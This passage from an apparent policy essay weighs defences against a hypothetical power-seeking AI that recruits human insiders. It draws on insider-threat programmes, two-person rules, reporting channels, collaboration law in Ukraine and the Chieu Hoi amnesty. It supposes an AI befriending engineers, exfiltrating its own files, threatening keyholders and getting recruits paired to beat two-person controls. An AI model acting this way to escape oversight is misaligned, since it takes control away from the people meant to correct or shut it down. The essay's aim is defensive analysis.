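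| Punishment | Knowing help from people the courts can reach | Trials and unjust convictions | Helpers see nothing to gain by stopping |
| Pardons for people who stop | Further help from people who regret the first step | Some offenders go free, and some defectors are false | Only people with little to confess come forward |

### Insider-risk programmes

Insider-risk programmes use background checks, monitoring and reports from colleagues to look for employees who might misuse their access. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how such programmes have failed at nuclear sites and elsewhere. Insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

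Background checks are poor at catching people who change after they are hired. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee at a Russian plant for many years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Similarly, an AI could befriend an engineer long after his company had cleared him. Even continued checks can fail. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while he was spying for the Soviet Union. Hiring more guards is also risky, because guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites.

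Colleagues often notice that something is wrong. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97% had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, but their organisations ignored the signs. This figure makes detection look easier than it is, because the study began with known saboteurs and doesn't show how many other employees behaved just as oddly and did no harm.

Organisations can also have reasons to ignore very clear warning signs. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, but all his formal evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing him would have been slow and difficult, and the army wanted to keep psychiatrists. He was also about to move to another base, where others would have to deal with him, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his views would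 look discriminatory. An AI company short of engineers might ignore warning signs about a valued one for similar reasons.

Insider threat programmes are expensive and slow to build. The US Justice Department spent $21.8 million on its programme in 2020 and had 73 positions for it, according to ASIS International's *The State of Insider Threat Initiatives 10 Years After Snowden*. The US Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began its programme in 2014. *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by the government's audit office (GAO), found that the department still hadn't fully implemented the programme nine years later and wasn't ensuring that employees were trained to recognise and report threats.

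### Safe ways to report an approach

Few other measures are as cost-effective as encouraging employees to report an AI that tries to recruit them. An employee may know about such an attempt before any monitoring system detects it. In the earlier illustration with a hundred gatekeepers, raising each person's chance of reporting from 1% to 10% cut the AI's chance of finding a recruit from 43% to 9%.

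Requiring people to report suspicious behaviour isn't enough. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did.

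People who have already taken a small step toward collaborating need to be able to report too. Fondren's first papers for his Chinese contact contained nothing secret, and he could have gone to the authorities then with few consequences. If a company dismissed anyone who admitted to accepting a few hundred dollars from a suspicious client, staff who had taken the money would keep quiet, and the client could threaten to expose them.

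The reporting channel also has to be out of the AI's reach. A report sent through the company's computers might go to the AI it is about, so staff should be able to speak to a named person, preferably outside the company. Managers can test the channel by sending staff fake offers and counting how many they report. But if managers do this too often, staff may assume that a real offer is another test.

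### Two-person rules

Under two-person control, nobody can access something valuable alone. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) finds the practice in banks, casinos, drug companies, airline cockpits and nuclear weapons work. It can rely on equipment, such as a vault with two locks, or on a procedure people must follow. An AI laboratory could require that two people take part in copying a model's files or changing the systems that monitor it.

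The benefit depends heavily on whether the two people decide independently. With a hundred gatekeepers who could each act alone and a 1% chance of recruiting each, the AI had a 63% chance of success. Suppose the laboratory instead puts them in 50 fixed pairs and both members have to take part. If they decide independently, the chance that the AI fully recruits at least one pair is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)^50 ≈ 0.5%

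But partners work together, hear the same arguments and may be friends. If recruiting one gives the AI a 20% chance of having the other as well, the result is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^50 ≈ 9.5%

| Who can give access | Chance that the AI gets it |
|---|---|
| Any one of the 100 people | 63% |
| Any two of the 100, deciding independently | 26% |
| Either of 50 fixed partners with the other, where one recruit gives a 20% chance of the second | 9.5% |
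| The same 50 fixed pairs, deciding independently | 0.5% |

The 26% is a reason not to let staff choose their own partners. Two recruits who didn't know about each other would be no danger under fixed pairs, but if they could choose their partners, the AI could introduce them. Reshuffling the pairs would make friendships less likely, but two recruits could wait until they were paired. With random pairs, they would have a 1 in 99 chance of being paired at each reshuffle, and about a 64% chance of being paired at least once in a hundred reshuffles.

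Nobody has measured the 20%. Bunn and Sagan report that about 10% of the crimes in one database of insider crime involved several insiders. This is a share of crimes, so it can't replace the 20% in the formula, but it suggests that independence is a bad assumption. Nuclear security experts seem to assume independence anyway. In a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

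Criminals have also beaten the rule by force. In 2004 thieves took relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast hostage, and the two men opened the vault together, letting the thieves leave with £26.5 million. In the Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow Airport in 1983, an employee told the robbers which two guards had the keys and parts of the combination. The robbers poured fuel over the guards until they gave in. An AI that could read the staff rota wouldn't need an employee to tell it whom to threaten. A compulsory delay before files leave the building would give a third person time to notice, whether the AI used threats or deception.

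A laboratory might let an AI system act as the second person to save labour. If that system shared the aims of the AI seeking access, one human recruit would again be enough.

### Payment checks and AI employers

Banks in most countries have to verify who their customers are. In July 2025 the GENIUS Act extended similar duties in the United States to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. An issuer has to identify its own account holders, but the tokens can then pass between people who have no account with it.

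These checks mostly mean that an AI would need one more human, someone with a genuine passport who could open accounts and pay everyone else. This person would probably know more than the people he paid, and the police could find him. A check that forced an AI to rely on a few such people would therefore be useful even if it never blocked a payment. But European banks already had to identify customers while Russia was paying its saboteurs a few hundred euros each, so small sums evidently get through by some route. Tighter checks may also exclude people without documents from legitimate work.

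On RentAHuman, the checks are mostly on workers, when they should be on employers. Many listings require workers to prove who they are, but workers can't rely on the labels that describe the employer.

Recent disclosure laws cover parts of this problem. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A 2025 Maine law prohibits using chatbots in trade in ways that could mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Legislators wrote these laws with customers and human employers in mind. A freelancer whom an AI agent pays to photograph a building isn't a consumer, and if a human posts the listing for the agent,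 the freelancer may never interact with the AI.

A law could require every job offer to say whether an AI chose the task and is directing the work. Many people wouldn't care, judging by how many applied for jobs on RentAHuman, and an AI willing to break the law would lie. The law might still help the police, who could act against a false statement before they could prove that the job was part of anything worse.

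Telling workers who is responsible for a job and what it is for would probably be more useful than telling them that an AI requested it. The man who walked in circles in front of Porto's city hall had no way to judge whether his video could hurt anyone, and knowing that an AI had requested it wouldn't have helped him judge.

### Rules for officials

The Dutch guidelines of 1937 told officials to stop working when staying did more harm than good, but left them to judge when that was. Digeser doubts that anyone can settle borderline cases once an occupation has begun. The occupier and the people who might help it don't meet to agree on what counts as collaboration, and an occupation is a bad time for a community to develop new norms. Governments could write rules about collaborating with AI before they have a hostile one to deal with. The rules would be somewhat arbitrary, but an official who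 has to answer a demand by the end of the day may be better off with an arbitrary rule than with a principle he has to interpret.

Such rules should name the specific acts they forbid. For example, they could forbid officials from giving an AI the power to dismiss the people who can switch it off, or from giving up the ability to switch it off in a negotiation. They could also guarantee continued pay for anyone who refuses to collaborate, since some people in occupied Kherson held out until their salaries from Kyiv stopped.

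Setting deadlines for the other side to deliver might make collaboration based on vague promises less likely. Digeser describes how Germany asked Vichy for particular favours and hinted at better treatment, without committing itself to anything. Nobody had defined what a real partnership would require, so Vichy's supporters could take any small concession as progress. It would have been harder to treat small concessions this way if the government had a rule to end talks when the other side missed a fixed deadline.

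There is little evidence that written rules change what officials do under pressure. The elected official from the Kherson region who refused to head the Russian administration cited his oath, but he might have refused without one. Strict rules can also prevent a bargain that would have saved lives, which is the lesser-evil argument. Strict rules are most useful where the hostile power needs the official and can't easily replace him.

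### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement among states on 30 November 2026. He calls it the Manchester Compact, and its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
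- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants the group's members to sign the compact at a summit that November, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

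Reporting incidents quickly could expose a power-seeking AI while it still had few helpers. If states agreed on what losing control looked like, one of them would also find it harder to protect an AI while calling it an ordinary business. But the four guardrails are mostly about developers. They don't commit a state to refuse a deal with a hostile AI, or say what the others would do if one accepted. The term "human control" could also cover a government that signs whatever an AI proposes, much as French officials kept their formal authority while carrying out German policy.

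President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without the United States, the compact would leave out the home of several leading AI companies. It could still be worth signing, since a smaller group of states could deny an AI money and computers in their own territory. However, Park and Tegmark's model suggests that the first steps towards unity may bring little benefit.

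### Punishment under Ukraine's law

Ukraine made "collaborative activity" a crime in March 2022, mainly to discourage people from working with the Russian occupiers. *Four years of “prevention”* (Deputat, Syniuk and Demura, 2026), a study for ZMINA, examines how the law has worked since then.

By the end of 2025 the security service had opened 8,780 cases. About 70% came under the two parts of the law that cover leading posts in the occupation administration and posts in its law enforcement bodies. The public register held 3,103 judgments, and courts had acquitted only 11 people.

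| Year | Offences recorded | Cases in which someone became a suspect | Cases sent to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,207 | 1,305 | 984 |
| 2024 | 2,420 | 1,148 | 853 |
| 2025 | 1,714 | 719 | 523 |

The fall in recorded offences doesn't show that the law deterred anyone. Recorded minor offences dropped from 709 to 64 as investigators turned away from them, and the total also depends on how much Ukraine can find out about places it doesn't control. In 2025, courts tried more than 80% of cases about leadership and law enforcement posts without the defendant present. Many of these defendants must be living under Russian protection, where a Ukrainian sentence matters to them only if they expect Russia to lose.

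Some of the people the courts can reach are hard to see as dangerous. Courts have convicted firefighters who kept working under occupation. Deputat and colleagues find that judges increasingly treat staying in occupied territory as evidence that someone acted willingly, and seldom look closely at coercion. Some suspects have spent up to three years in detention.

People convicted of collaboration in Ukraine have limited rights to compensation for war damage, according to Babel's *Ukrainian courts are handing down real sentences to people who helped others*. Some went to Russia in prisoner exchanges and had to renounce their Ukrainian citizenship in writing. A person in an occupied town who expects this treatment has less reason to hope that Ukraine retakes the town.

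A law against helping a hostile AI could go wrong in the same way. If it covered anyone whose work kept the AI running, it would cover engineers who supply electricity to both its computers and the local hospital. A safer law would exempt essential services and require proof that defendants knew they were helping a hostile AI. Prosecutors would then lose some cases against people who had guessed the truth and avoided asking.

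### Giving helpers a way back

In 1963 the South Vietnamese government began offering pardons to the Vietcong under a programme called Chieu Hoi, or "Open Arms". More than 194,000 accepted, according to *The Chieu Hoi Program in South Vietnam, 1963-1971* (Koch, 1973). They spent 45 to 60 days at a centre, where officials questioned them and offered political lessons and job training. They were then exempt from military service for six months.

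The cost per defector rose from $14 in 1963 to $350 in 1969, but American officials thought no other measure against the insurgency gave better value. The Vietcong made defection punishable by death, which suggests they took it seriously. Defections peaked in 1969, when 47,023 people defected. About 28,000 were Vietcong fighters, equal to a fifth of the Vietcong's estimated strength, although the two figures come from separate estimates.

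Koch had worked on the programme, and the government was still trying to remove inflated numbers from its statistics. Nobody had a reliable way to follow defectors after they left the centres. Some were Vietcong agents, but there is no total for these either. There is no record of any defector changing sides again during the Vietcong's great offensive of 1968, although many people feared they would, and many defectors fought to defend the centres.

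Most defectors were young farmers of low rank who had served for less than a year and were tired, afraid or needed at home. Few senior members defected. Pardons for people who had helped an AI would probably attract similar people, such as a freelancer who had become frightened of the AI he worked for. The AI could easily replace him, but he could tell investigators how it had found and paid him. A pardon would achieve much less with an engineer who had already copied the AI's files to a computer abroad.

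Defection also depended on confidence in the government making the offer. The number of defectors fell from about 1,700 a month in May 1963 to fewer than 100 a month by November, when a coup overthrew the president. An offer of pardon is therefore likely to become less effective as people lose confidence that the AI will be defeated, which is when the offer is most needed.

France passed amnesty laws in 1951 and 1953, years too late to persuade anyone to stop helping Germany, but the laws helped former collaborators return to ordinary life. Norway's government in exile had expected the trials of collaborators to finish within a year of liberation, but they lasted until 1957. The authorities resisted a broad amnesty, partly because it would have rewarded people whose cases happened to come up late. Many of those convicted still faced rejection from their communities after serving their sentences.

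Announcing a pardon in advance could change behaviour early enough to matter, but it would also make helping less risky. A reduced sentence may not be enough to make a helper confess. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of being caught and would then get ten years in prison, he expects one year on average, so an offer of two years gives him no reason to come forward. A government could offer a full pardon to people who report early and have done nothing irreversible, and make the offer less generous as time passes. It could keep long sentences for those who knowingly gave an AI something that nobody could take back.

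### When the accusation does the harm

After the war, people in France, Norway, Italy and the Low Countries shaved the heads of tens of thousands of women they accused of collaborating. Some had informed on people or supported the Germans in other ways. But Digeser reports that at least half of the French cases rested on "a relationship" with a German, which sometimes meant only that the woman had met Germans in a group or through her job. Very few men faced a similar charge.

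Governments have also used accusations of collaboration against whole peoples. Stalin deported the Crimean Tatars, the Chechens and others during the Second World War, probably on a charge of mass treason. In 1967 the Soviet Union conceded that the charge of collaboration against all Crimean Tatars had been groundless. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, people accused sex workers, homosexuals and drug dealers of collaboration, although many of them had not helped Israel.

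Digeser traces these abuses to a reversal in reasoning. People under occupation assume that whatever helps the enemy harms their community. Since nobody can say exactly what counts as help, they may come to assume that whatever harms the community helps the enemy. Anyone whose way of life seems to weaken the group can then be seen as a collaborator, even if they have done nothing for the enemy.

People frightened of AI could reason in the same way about a man with an AI companion, or a woman whose employer makes her use a chatbot. Advocates of AI welfare, who think AI systems may have interests that matter morally, would be especially exposed to suspicion because they argue for restraint towards the machines. Yet arguing that a laboratory shouldn't mistreat its models gives no material help to an AI trying to take power. Calling these people traitors would also harm security, because a power-seeking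 AI might well approach them first, and they would be less likely to report it to somebody who already suspected them.

The murder of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, is the hardest case for this view. In 1984, after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in Sikhism's holiest temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, saying she couldn't claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two Sikh guards killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for political reasons.

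But moving a guard to the perimeter is much milder than calling him a traitor, because he keeps his job and his reputation. Judges step aside from cases that involve their friends, and no one accuses them of corruption. Similarly, when a laboratory plans to shut down a model, it could ask an engineer who is deeply attached to that model to work on something else.
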